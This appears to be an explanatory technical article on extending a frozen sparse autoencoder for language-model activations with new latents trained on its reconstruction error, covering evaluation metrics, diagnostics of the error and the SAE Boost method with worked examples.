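# Extending a frozen sparse autoencoder with new latents trained on its reconstruction error

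## Sparse autoencoders, their reconstruction error, and why one would freeze them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can interpret. It approximates each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually train SAEs on a broad sample of web text, and the approximation is less accurate on specialised text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B that accounted for about 72% of the variance in the model's internal states on general web text, 57% on chemistry and 46% on Russian. To reduce this error, they kept the existing dictionary unchanged and added a small set of new entries trained on what the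 old ones failed to reconstruct. Only a handful of studies have tested such extensions, mostly at one layer of one or two models.

### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The values of that vector at a given point in the model are the token's activations there. SAEs most often take their input from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 entries for each token.

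A single entry rarely stands for a single concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey at length, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A feature here is a property that the language model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from activations alone, in two steps:

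f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The vector x holds the activations of one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector f(x), most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder turns f(x) back into an approximation x̂ of the original. Each entry of f(x) belongs to one latent. Row i of W_enc is latent i's encoder direction: its inner product with x, plus a bias, gives the latent's pre-activation, and the function σ sets most pre-activations to zero. A latent fires on a token when its entry f_i(x) is above zero. Column i of W_dec, written w_i below, is the latent's decoder direction, so the reconstruction is a plain sum:

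x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i(x) w_i

The reconstruction is a sum over latents, so adding a new latent leaves the existing terms unchanged, provided σ gives the old latents the same activations as before.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss averaged over many tokens:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second, with weight λ, penalises latent activity. Lowering one tends to raise the other, since fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction. *Position* (2025) justifies this trade-off by noting that a whole dataset may span many concepts while any one sentence contains very few. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) as S. Training can also lower this penalty by shrinking every activation, so the SAE underestimates how strongly a feature is present. Newer designs control the number of active latents instead.

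Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a latent matches a feature, which is why the two words stay separate here.

### Which latents fire

Two rules for σ dominate current work, and they differ on whether one latent's firing depends on the others.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs, giving each latent its own learned threshold. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents. Because that number changes in jumps, it gives no usable gradient for the thresholds, so training uses an approximate gradient in a narrow window around each threshold. Whether a latent fires depends only on its own pre-activation.

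Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed ranking activations instead. BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B tokens and sets the rest to zero. The designer chooses k, the average number of active latents per token, directly, whereas JumpReLU needs a search over λ. The number of active latents can still vary widely between tokens. In one of their SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80.

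The drawback of BatchTopK is that latents compete to be active, so adding a new one can turn off an old one. Take a batch of two tokens with k = 1, and three latents whose pre-activations are 5, 4 and 3 on the first token and 2, 1 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values, 5 and 4. If we add a fourth latent with a pre-activation of 6 on the first token, BatchTopK keeps the 6 and the 5 and sets the old latent at 4 to zero, although none of its weights changed. With JumpReLU thresholds of 1.5, the values 5, 4, 3 and 2 would pass before and after the addition.

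Activations normally compete only during training. At inference, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with one global threshold, the smallest surviving activation in each batch averaged over many batches, so that a token's reconstruction no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same, and Koriagin and colleagues convert both their original SAE and its extension this way. An extension reintroduces competition if it ranks old and new latents together in one pool.

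### Measuring a reconstruction

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. For an SAE with fixed thresholds, it varies with the text. The Qwen SAE of Koriagin and colleagues, trained with k = 50, averages 50 active latents on general text, 47 on chemistry and 57 on Russian.

Explained variance (EV) compares the squared error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation x̄:

EV = 1 − mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

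A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0.

The third measure is how much the language model's cross-entropy rises when x̂ replaces x at the SAE's layer and the remaining layers run as usual. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, and its rise measures the damage done by the reconstruction. Koriagin and colleagues describe their measure as a change in cross-entropy, but the values they print (2.385 on general text, for example) look more like totals. If so, a percentage improvement computed from them understates the share of the damage repaired. Other papers report "loss recovered", which rescales the result against deleting the activation. Shi and colleagues point out that some papers delete the activation by setting it to zero and others by setting it to its mean, and that the two scales are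 not comparable.

EV and spliced cross-entropy do not always improve together, because a direction can have large variance but little effect on the model's predictions, or the reverse. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with target L0 values of 80 and 160. The higher target barely changed EV but generally improved spliced cross-entropy.

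### The error, and why rare concepts end up in it

An SAE's reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of an activation x that its reconstruction x̂ leaves out. Shi and colleagues write that features with no latent, latent activations that an L1 penalty has shrunk, and dense structure that no sum of a few directions captures well may all contribute to it. Adding latents mainly helps with the missing features.

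Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a latent, largely because the loss is averaged over tokens. If a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens and cuts the squared error by Δ each time, under a penalty of λ per active latent, it lowers the average loss by p(Δ − λ). A latent for a pattern found on one token in a hundred therefore lowers the average loss 10,000 times as much as one for a technical term found on one in a million, if each lowers the loss by the same amount per occurrence. When the number of latents is limited, the common pattern gets one first. The rare term also provides few examples to learn from. Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens in batches of 4,096, so a one-in-a-million term would appear about once every 244 batches.

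Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery on artificial activations, where the true features are known. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with firing probabilities from about three in a million to about 6%, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, enough for one per direction. All four designs reached an EV of 0.71, but three of them, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK (which keeps the k strongest latents on every token), recovered 43%. A respectable EV therefore guarantees little about recovery. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Neither a shortage of latents nor rarity alone can explain these results, because when the researchers made every feature equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered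 3 of 3,200. The experiment is better evidence about which features SAEs recover than about why they miss the others.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, where reconstruction error falls as the frequency of a word sequence rises. The most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning.

Better training recovers some of the rare features. On synthetic data, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) finds that rare features benefit from auxiliary losses and from resampling, which restarts inactive latents along directions of the remaining error. A larger dictionary also helps, though Koriagin and colleagues cite an estimate that covering rare concepts reliably would take billions of latents. Training at scale already takes a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues quote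 a figure of over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for Gemma Scope, Google's public suite of more than 400 SAEs.

### Why keep the old latents

Other people's work refers to particular latents in a finished SAE by number. Continuing to train the SAE on new text to fill its gaps could change what those latents represent, which would make the references wrong.

Researchers share public SAE suites and accumulate records about their latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for example, takes the firing frequencies of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, a public site that publishes such data. Interventions also depend on specific latents. He et al. steered a model towards refusing requests with latents that fire often and strongly on refusals. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method for preventing misalignment by blocking latents, keeps the SAE frozen through all later analysis and fine-tuning.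 Monitors and circuits depend on specific latents too. A monitor might raise an alarm when latent 4,217 exceeds some value, and a circuit is a graph of the latents through which a model performs a task. Shi et al. describe circuits of roughly 100 latents that explain most of a small model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement.

Further training can change what each of these references means. Changing a latent's encoder direction or threshold changes which tokens it fires on, and changing its decoder direction changes what it adds to the reconstruction. The label attached to the latent's number may then be wrong. When Koriagin and colleagues fully fine-tuned an SAE on domain text, it also lost much of its accuracy on general text. Training a new SAE from scratch doesn't preserve the references either. When Leask and colleagues trained two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size from different random starts,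 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Even with this fairly high agreement, someone would still have to match the latents and recheck their labels, and the remaining 6% had no counterpart that close.

A frozen SAE avoids all this. Its weights and thresholds stay fixed, so each old latent gives the same value as before on any given activation. This also helps with circuits, which usually include an error node for e. An extension divides that node into some named latents and a smaller remainder, while the existing latent nodes keep their activations.

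The argument for freezing is continuity, but freezing preserves a latent's defects along with its label. The argument holds even if the old latents are not the right units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs of different sizes divide up the same activations differently and that none supplies a unique and complete list of units. Someone with no labels, monitors or results to protect has much less reason to freeze anything.

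### The task stated formally

Let x̂(x) be the frozen SAE's reconstruction. An extension consists of n added latents, each with an activation g_j(x) that is zero on most tokens and a decoder direction v_j. Their joint output is

ê(x) = Σ g_j(x) v_j, for j = 1 to n,

and the combined reconstruction is x̂(x) + ê(x). The added latents should satisfy two conditions:

- On domain text, the mean of ‖x − (x̂ + ê)‖² is small. Since x − x̂ = e, this is the mean of ‖e − ê‖², so the old SAE's error is the target for the new latents.
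- On general text, the mean of ‖ê‖² is close to zero.

The second condition is stricter than requiring that the reconstruction of general text get no worse. An added latent that fired on general text could improve the reconstruction there, but analyses of that text using only the old latents would then omit a term of the reconstruction. The condition also explains why ê has no bias of its own in Koriagin and colleagues' design, since a bias would add a constant to the reconstruction of every token, whatever the subject of the text.

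Researchers have used three methods to cover a new domain, and not all of them meet both conditions. The first, used by Koriagin and colleagues, trains a small residual SAE to output the frozen SAE's error on domain text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses the second, which trains or fine-tunes a specialised SAE on the domain text itself. The third, stitching, inserts latents from one SAE into another SAE of the same model and layer. Leask and colleagues devised it to compare SAEs of different sizes.

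## Measuring what the frozen autoencoder misses in the new domain

Extending a frozen SAE makes sense only if its error on domain text is unusually large and if new latents can reduce that error. EV, L0 and spliced cross-entropy, each computed on general and on domain text, settle the first question. They leave the second open, because a large error has at least four possible causes:

- **Missing directions.** The language model represents features for which the SAE has no latent.
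- **Old latents at the wrong strength.** The direction is in the dictionary, but the encoder gives it too large or too small a value, or a threshold holds it at zero.
- **A shifted average.** Activations on domain text differ from those on general text by a roughly constant vector.
- **No sparse linear structure.** No sum of a few directions, old or new, would approximate the error well.

Only missing directions clearly call for new latents. The other causes can produce an equally low EV.

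### Comparing general and domain text

The comparison needs held-out text of both kinds, run through the same model and layer with the same token-exclusion rules. Koriagin and colleagues report such baselines for two SAEs before any extension. One is a Qwen SAE they trained on educational web pages, mostly in English. The other comes from Llama Scope, a public suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Text | EV, Qwen SAE | L0, Qwen SAE | EV, Llama Scope | L0, Llama Scope |
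|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 50 | 0.672 | 55 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 56 | 0.668 | 55 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 47 | 0.551 | 52 |
| Dutch | 0.568 | 48 | – | – |
| German | 0.559 | 52 | – | – |
| Italian | 0.543 | 53 | – | – |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 54 | – | – |
| Polish | 0.510 | 52 | – | – |
| Russian | 0.455 | 57 | 0.657 | 54 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 58 | – | – |

On Japanese, the Qwen SAE loses more than half of its EV. On Russian, it loses 26 points, while the Llama Scope SAE loses less than two. The two SAEs come from different language models and different training runs, so the contrast has no single obvious explanation. But a gap measured on one SAE doesn't predict the gap on another, so anyone planning an extension has to measure their own SAE.

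L0 is harder to interpret. On Russian, the Qwen SAE uses more latents than on general text but explains less, as one would expect if old latents respond to fragments of unfamiliar activations. On chemistry, it uses fewer latents than on general text. The latents it needs may be missing, or they may exist but have pre-activations just below their thresholds.

We need to know how much the frozen SAE raises cross-entropy, but the values that Koriagin and colleagues report appear to be totals. The total is lower on chemistry (0.935) than on general text (2.385) even though EV is much worse on chemistry, probably because chemistry text is easier to predict. Their results still give a lower bound on the increase. If the extended SAE does no better than the original activations would, the frozen SAE raises cross-entropy by at least as much as the extension lowers it. That is at least 2.66 nats per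 token on Russian, 0.19 on UN debates and 0.17 on chemistry. The bounds for UN debates and chemistry are almost equal, though the EV gap is under 3 points for UN debates and about 15 for chemistry, so EV alone may rank domains badly.

EV also depends on how varied the text is. If general text has a variance of 100 and the SAE leaves a squared error of 28, EV is 0.72. If the domain text is more uniform, with a variance of 60, the same error of 28 gives an EV of 0.53. Reporting the raw squared error beside EV shows when EV has dropped even though the error hasn't grown.

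A handful of tokens can distort the comparison much more severely. In many models a few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous activations along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the unexplained variance, 1 − EV, into the part along that direction and the part in all the others:

(1 − EV) = w₁ (1 − EV₁) + (1 − w₁)(1 − EV_rest)

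Here w₁ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so when w₁ is close to 1, EV is close to 1 however poorly they reconstruct the other directions. Their SAEs for a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B had an EV of 99.96% while missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that 33% doubled to 66% in a new domain, EV would fall only to about 99.93% by the same formula, a drop that would look like noise.

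Dropping tokens with unusually large activations fixes the problem. Delisle and Tan tried this in an evaluation of another public Qwen suite, removing activations more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median norm. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens at the early and middle layers they tested. The unexplained variance outside the dominant direction went from 92 to 220 times the overall figure before the removal to about 1.03 times after it. Dropping only the first token of each text works for Llama-3.1-8B, where the dominant direction's share falls from 97% to 3%, but not for Qwen-2.5-7B, where it stays at 99.7%. A well-reconstructed dominant direction would push EV above the 0.719 in the table, so Koriagin and colleagues' layer or preprocessing presumably avoids the problem.

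Even in a clean comparison, a small gap doesn't prove that the autoencoder has latents for the domain's features. An autoencoder can have a respectable EV and still recover features very poorly, as in the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues. A small gap also doesn't mean that new latents would achieve little, because the autoencoder reconstructs general text imperfectly too. The extension for UN debates raised EV by eight points, about three times the original gap.

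### Checking for an offset

The cheapest diagnosis is to average the error. Write ē for the mean of e over the domain sample. The squared error then splits exactly:

mean ‖e‖² = ‖ē‖² + mean ‖e − ē‖²

The ratio of ‖ē‖² to the total is the share of the error that adding a single constant vector would remove. On general text it should be close to zero, since training adjusts the bias b_dec until the average error vanishes. It may be larger on Russian text or legal contracts.

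Some published EV figures exclude this component. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), which compares general and specialised SAEs on medical text, computes EV as 1 − Var(x − x̂)/Var(x). Taking the variance of the error subtracts its mean, ē, so a constant offset does not lower EV. The definition used here has mean ‖x − x̂‖² in the numerator, so it includes the offset in full. The difference between the two EVs on the same text gives the offset as a share of the activation variance.

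Nobody seems to have published how much of the gap a constant offset accounts for in a specialised domain, which is an important omission from the evidence for extensions. Koriagin and colleagues' residual SAEs have no bias, but one added latent that fires on every Russian token would have the same effect. So a rise in EV after an extension may come partly from newly captured features and partly from a constant "this is Russian" vector. The offset may well be a genuine feature of the model, but it needs only one latent, so there is little reason to train a thousand if it accounts for most of the gap.

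### Checking the strength of the old latents

For latents that fire at the wrong strength, the crudest check is to rescale the whole reconstruction. O'Neill and colleagues use the factor γ for which x̂/γ comes closest to x in squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ = mean ‖x̂‖² / mean (x̂ · x)

A γ below 1 means that the SAE systematically undershoots. They found values close to 1 both for their own medical SAEs and for Gemma Scope. Subtracting the mean activation from both x and x̂ first is safer, because a large component shared by every token pulls γ towards 1 and can hide undershooting in the rest.

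Comparing the lengths of x and x̂ is not a substitute for computing γ. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. Undershooting could cause this, but so could reproducing some directions perfectly and omitting the others. If the omitted part is orthogonal to x̂ and holds 19% of the squared length of x, then x̂ is 10% shorter than x and γ is exactly 1.

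One global factor can't detect errors that cancel because some latents are too strong and others too weak. A stricter check keeps the decoder directions fixed, discards the encoder's output, and searches for a better set of activations for each token. Engels and colleagues did this with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that picks directions one at a time and refits their strengths, allowing it as many latents per token as the SAE had used. On general text, this reduced unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%. Any additional improvement from the refit in a new domain, compared with general text, measures the part of the gap due to the encoder.

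A large excess would be a reason not to add new latents, because a latent trained on this error would mostly duplicate a direction already in the dictionary. However, the refit has tens of thousands of directions to choose from, so it can approximate an unfamiliar feature with an arbitrary handful of old ones. In that case, the better fit is not evidence that those latents' labels apply.

### When old latents fire in new contexts

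A latent can also start to respond to something new. The best evidence comes from chat models, which are base language models trained further to follow instructions. Researchers found in 2024 that SAEs trained on a base model often reconstruct the chat model's activations well, and attributed this to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that similarity only partly explains this. In their view, further training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

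The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each, and changed the text and the model separately. Moving from web text to chat logs, with the base model unchanged, raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3%. The Qwen models showed almost no increase in either step, which the researchers attributed to conversations in Qwen's original training data.

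To test the drift account, they ran identical web text through both models and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13 to 17% of the total. The SAE's squared error on the chat activation, divided by the squared distance between the chat and base activations, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active per token, the two models shared between about 18 and 67, so the SAE could still reconstruct the chat activations but used a partly different set of latents.

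This is suggestive, but the second ratio needs a baseline. An SAE that always keeps 100 latents may swap many of the weakest ones after a tiny change in the activation, and a low overlap partly reflects that. In one small chat model, the researchers also intervened on base-SAE latents that had become active on harmful instructions. This changed how often the model refused, which is stronger evidence that the drift affects behaviour. But SAEs trained directly on the chat models left about 9% less variance unexplained than the base SAEs did, despite training on a quarter as many tokens, so the base SAEs were missing some features or some better directions for them.

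The closest parallel to a new domain is the 5% that came from new text alone. That is small compared with chemistry, where the Qwen SAE's unexplained variance rises from 0.281 to 0.429, and drift may contribute little to gaps of that size. Drift still matters because it can make labels wrong while leaving EV almost intact. A frozen latent always gives the same value on the same activation, but domain text brings new activations. To check for drift, one can list the old latents whose firing rate rises most between general and domain text, and read the passages on which they fire. If a latent labelled "legal protections" fires consistently on chemical stability, the domain has a feature with no latent of its own, regardless of the reconstruction error.

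### What the error contains

After removing the offset and checking the old latents, one must still determine whether the remaining error has structure that new latents could use. Engels and colleagues first posted the main study of this question in 2024. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on general text only.

Their method is to predict the error from the activation with a single matrix B, fitted by least squares:

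e ≈ Bx

Bx is called the linear error, and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error. The split assumes that a feature with no latent passes into the error unchanged. If its direction barely overlaps with the directions that the SAE does reconstruct, a matrix can pick it out of x and reproduce it. The SAE's errors on features it has learned depend on which latents fire, and a fixed matrix can't capture that dependence. The test uses only about 150,000 tokens to fit B and 97,000 to evaluate it, all taken from beyond the 200th token of each passage because SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily.

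The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The share was lower for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. A simpler regression that predicted only the squared length of the error explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that squared length. Undershooting doesn't account for the matrix's result, because if B merely restored a shrunken x̂, its output would point the same way as x, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

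Larger SAEs had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error, at least in the middle layers and at a fixed L0. This fits the idea that larger SAEs reduce error by learning features that smaller ones lack. Large SAEs did badly on the same tokens as small ones, so switching to a wider SAE from the same suite may not fix poor reconstruction in a difficult domain.

The researchers then trained a new SAE on each part of the error, which is the experiment closest to an extension. They chose a Gemma-2-9B SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained the new SAEs on roughly 100 million tokens. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. Latents from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test in which a language model writes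 a description of a latent and uses it to predict where the latent fires.

Both differences favour the linear error, but they are small. An SAE can recover some of what the matrix misses, and it recovers less than half of what the matrix predicts. When the researchers restored one part of the error or the other to the running model, the damage was roughly proportional to that part's size, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise. SAEs on earlier components of the network explained between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error.

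The part of the error that B can predict linearly isn't necessarily sparse. Directions that are all active on every token would be easy for B to predict but useless as a target for sparse latents. Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of unlearned features, dense structure and mistakes introduced by the SAE, and suspect that the first two make up most of the linear part. They tested this interpretation on synthetic activations, made by passing an SAE's own reconstructions back through it with some latents masked and known amounts of noise added. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise that represented dense structure and 0.90 with the noise that represented the SAE's mistakes. But the method failed, even without noise, when they replaced the reconstructions with sums of random directions. Its validity therefore depends on how real features are arranged, which nobody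 knows independently.

O'Neill and colleagues later applied the same split to a specialised domain and found that Gemma Scope SAEs leave more linearly predictable error on medical text than SAEs trained on such text, which is what missing directions would produce. For a decision about a particular domain, the split is most useful for comparing general text with domain text. New latents have a plausible target if linear error accounts for most of the increase between the two, and worse prospects if nonlinear error does, though the 54 and 59% figures suggest not much worse.

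### Testing for sparse structure

A small trial can settle what the matrix leaves open. One subtracts ē from the error, trains a few hundred latents on the remainder with only a few active per token, and measures the result on held-out documents. To be informative, the trial needs a dense method for comparison. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the natural choice because it finds the fixed set of directions that captures the most variance and uses all of them on every token. Delisle and Tan made this comparison for whole activations, allowing both methods 64 coefficients per token. Their SAEs did better than PCA but still left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

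Comparing the new latents with PCA on the reconstruction error separates missing features from dense structure. If the latents reconstruct the error clearly better than PCA with the same number of coefficients, fire on a small share of tokens and have recognisable subjects, they are good evidence of directions that the frozen SAE lacks. If PCA does as well, or if the new latents fire on almost every token, a larger extension would add latents without explaining much, and it is better to leave that part of the activation in the error term.

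## Training new latents on the reconstruction error, step by step

When the error on domain text has sparse structure that the frozen SAE lacks, a second SAE can learn that structure directly. A researcher posted an experiment using this method online in 2024. It paired a general SAE for Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma-2-2B, with a second SAE an eighth as large, trained on textbooks in one subject to output the general SAE's reconstruction error. The general SAE was expected to cover features common to all text, such as "this token is a verb", so that the new latents could represent features specific to the subject. Each subject's textbooks contained only 1 to 10 million tokens.

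Koriagin and colleagues published a larger version, SAE Boost, in 2025. For each domain, they trained a residual SAE with 1,024 latents on a billion tokens, at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B and of Llama-3.1-8B. The residual SAE averages 5 active latents per token, in addition to the 50 that they trained the frozen Qwen SAE to use. Each added latent is therefore active on about one token in 205 on average, or almost five million tokens during training.

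### The procedure

1. Run the language model on domain text and store each token's activation x at the frozen SAE's layer.
2. Pass each x through the frozen SAE to get x̂.
3. Subtract to get the target, e = x − x̂.
4. Train the residual SAE to output e. It computes ê = V σ(Ux + c), where row u_j of U is the encoder direction of added latent j, column v_j of V is its decoder direction, and c holds the encoder biases. The loss is ‖e − ê‖², plus a sparsity penalty in some designs.
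5. Replace the residual SAE's BatchTopK ranking with a fixed threshold computed on domain text.
6. At inference, run both SAEs on x and add their outputs, x̂ + ê.

Only U, V and c change during training. BatchTopK controls the number of active latents, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Koriagin and colleagues still include one in their loss, but don't give its weight.

Storage is the main practical problem in step 1. A billion activations from Qwen-2.5-7B, each with 3,584 entries of two bytes, take up about 7 terabytes. Compressing them saves space but does more damage here than in ordinary SAE training, because the target is only part of x. If the frozen SAE has an EV of 0.57, as on chemistry, rounding noise equal to 1% of the variance of x amounts to 2.3% of the variance of e. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) found that SAEs trained on activations in the usable compressed formats mostly lost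 features that would also disappear if training started from a different random seed. This is only partly reassuring, since in one of the SAEs only 15.9% of the 4,860 working latents were stable across seeds. Nobody seems to have run the same test on reconstruction errors.

The target in step 2 depends on the rule that decides which frozen latents fire. Under BatchTopK ranking, the Qwen SAE would average exactly 50 active latents on any text, but with its fixed threshold the average varies by domain. Errors computed under ranking would therefore differ from those the residual SAE has to correct at inference. Using the frozen SAE's inference threshold throughout avoids this mismatch. Koriagin and colleagues don't specify which rule they used at this step.

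### A worked example

Suppose activations have three entries and a frozen SAE has two latents, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The SAE has no biases, and its encoder measures the first two entries exactly. For x = (3, 0, 2), the reconstruction is (3, 0, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 2).

We now add one latent with a threshold of 1 and with encoder and decoder directions both equal to (0, 0, 1). Its pre-activation on x is 2, so it fires and outputs (0, 0, 2), which makes the combined reconstruction exact. On a general-text activation of (3, 1, 0), the frozen SAE is already exact, and the new latent does not fire because its pre-activation is 0.

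Gradient descent can find this decoder direction from a poor start. Suppose v begins at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the latent fires on x with strength 1. The remaining error is (−0.6, 0, 1.2), with a squared length of 1.8. The gradient with respect to v is −2 times this error, so a step of size 0.25 adds half the error to v. This changes v to (0.3, 0, 1.4) and reduces the squared error to 0.45. The direction has turned away from the first axis, even though the first entry of x is the largest. A new SAE trained on x itself would have to reconstruct (3, 0, 2), and 9 of the 13 units of squared length in that target lie along an axis that already has a latent.

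The same data allow a worse solution. Suppose every domain token with a 2 in the third entry also has a 3 in the first. A latent with encoder direction (2/3, 0, 0) and decoder direction (0, 0, 1) then has a pre-activation of 2 on x and corrects the error just as well. But it also fires on (3, 1, 0), where it wrongly adds (0, 0, 2) to a reconstruction that was exact. Both latents bring the loss on domain text to zero, so minimizing that loss does not favor the better one.

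### Why appended latents have the same loss

There is another way to add latents. One can append them to the frozen SAE's dictionary and train the enlarged SAE to reconstruct x, updating only the new weights. This looks like a different task, but the loss is the same:

e − ê = (x − x̂) − ê = x − (x̂ + ê)

‖e − ê‖² = ‖x − (x̂ + ê)‖²

The left side is the residual SAE's reconstruction loss, and the right side is the enlarged SAE's. If x̂ doesn't depend on the new weights, the gradients with respect to those weights are equal too. A sparsity penalty on the old latents is then constant, so it doesn't affect training. With the same starting weights, data order and optimiser, the two procedures produce the same latents.

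*Concept-SAE* (2025) uses the right-hand form for an image-recognition network. Some of its latents represent predefined concepts, and the others are free to represent whatever remains. The loss for the free latents compares the original activation with the sum of their output and the concept reconstruction.

Because of this equality, training newly added latents and training on the error have the same target, so any advantage of SAE Boost must come from something else in the set-up. Koriagin and colleagues argue instead that training newly added latents doesn't guarantee that they will capture the missing features, whereas training on the error targets those features exactly.

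### What can still differ

The equality fails if old and new latents share one limit on how many can be active, because new latents can then turn off old ones. Suppose there are three latents, one for each axis, and TopK keeps the two strongest. The third latent is new. On the activation (3, 1, 2), it displaces the old latent with value 1. This removes a squared error of 4 but adds one of 1, so the new latent reduces the error by 3, compared with 4 if it were trained on the frozen SAE's error alone.

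A shared budget is particularly bad for weak domain features. On (3, 1, 0.5), the new latent's value of 0.5 is too small to be selected, so it contributes nothing and gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. In *How Small Can We Go?*, the features that training reliably found tended to be strongly active and selected by a wide margin. With a separate budget, added latents compete only with each other.

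The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a latent's activation and halving the length of its decoder direction leaves its output unchanged but moves it up the ranking. The decoder directions in a shared pool therefore need to have equal length, or some latents will rank higher for reasons unrelated to how much error they remove.

Methods also differ in their biases and starting directions. Retraining the frozen SAE's output bias b_dec would shift the reconstruction of every token, including those in general text. Different starting directions lead to partly different latents.

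Koriagin and colleagues compared SAE Boost with appended latents, which they call "Extended SAE". Their description settles only some of these points.

| Setting | SAE Boost | Extended SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Added latents | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Training text | 1 billion domain tokens | 1 billion domain tokens |
| What trains | The residual SAE | Only the added latents |
| Latent budget | Separate, k = 5 | Unspecified |
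| Output bias | None beyond the frozen b_dec | Unspecified, though presumably the frozen b_dec |
| Starting directions | Unspecified | Random, or taken from the old latents most active on domain text |

The reported L0 values for Extended SAE fit neither a separate budget of five nor a shared budget of 55. With a separate budget of five, L0 on domain text should rise by about five, as it does for SAE Boost. With a shared budget of 55 and a threshold computed on domain text, L0 should be about 55 in every domain. The fully fine-tuned SAE shows this kind of consistency, averaging exactly its trained value of 50 in all three domains. But Extended SAE's L0 rises from 56 to 64 on UN debates, from 47 to 56 on chemistry and from 57 to 71 on Russian. One possible explanation is that the enlarged SAE kept the threshold computed on general text.

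Koriagin and colleagues suggest that Extended SAE loses accuracy on general text because its new latents act at the same time as the old ones. This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the interaction between the latents. Since the two methods also used different numbers of active latents, their scores don't show that the error is a better training target than the full activation.

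### Whether the encoder takes the activation or the error

In SAE Boost, the encoder takes x as its input, although its target is e. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) adapts boosting, a supervised learning technique in which each new model trains on the mistakes of the models before it. The first SAE reconstructs x, and each later SAE uses the remaining error as both its input and its target.

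The difference is easiest to see in the pre-activation of an added latent with encoder direction u. If the input is the error, the pre-activation before its bias is

u·e = u·x − u·b_dec − Σ f_i(x)(u·w_i).

The sum subtracts what the old latents already explain. In the worked example, this rules out the bad shortcut, because the error on (3, 1, 0) is zero and no encoder direction can detect anything in it. Real SAEs provide weaker protection against the shortcut. The Qwen SAE leaves 28% of the variance in general text unexplained, so its error there is far from zero.

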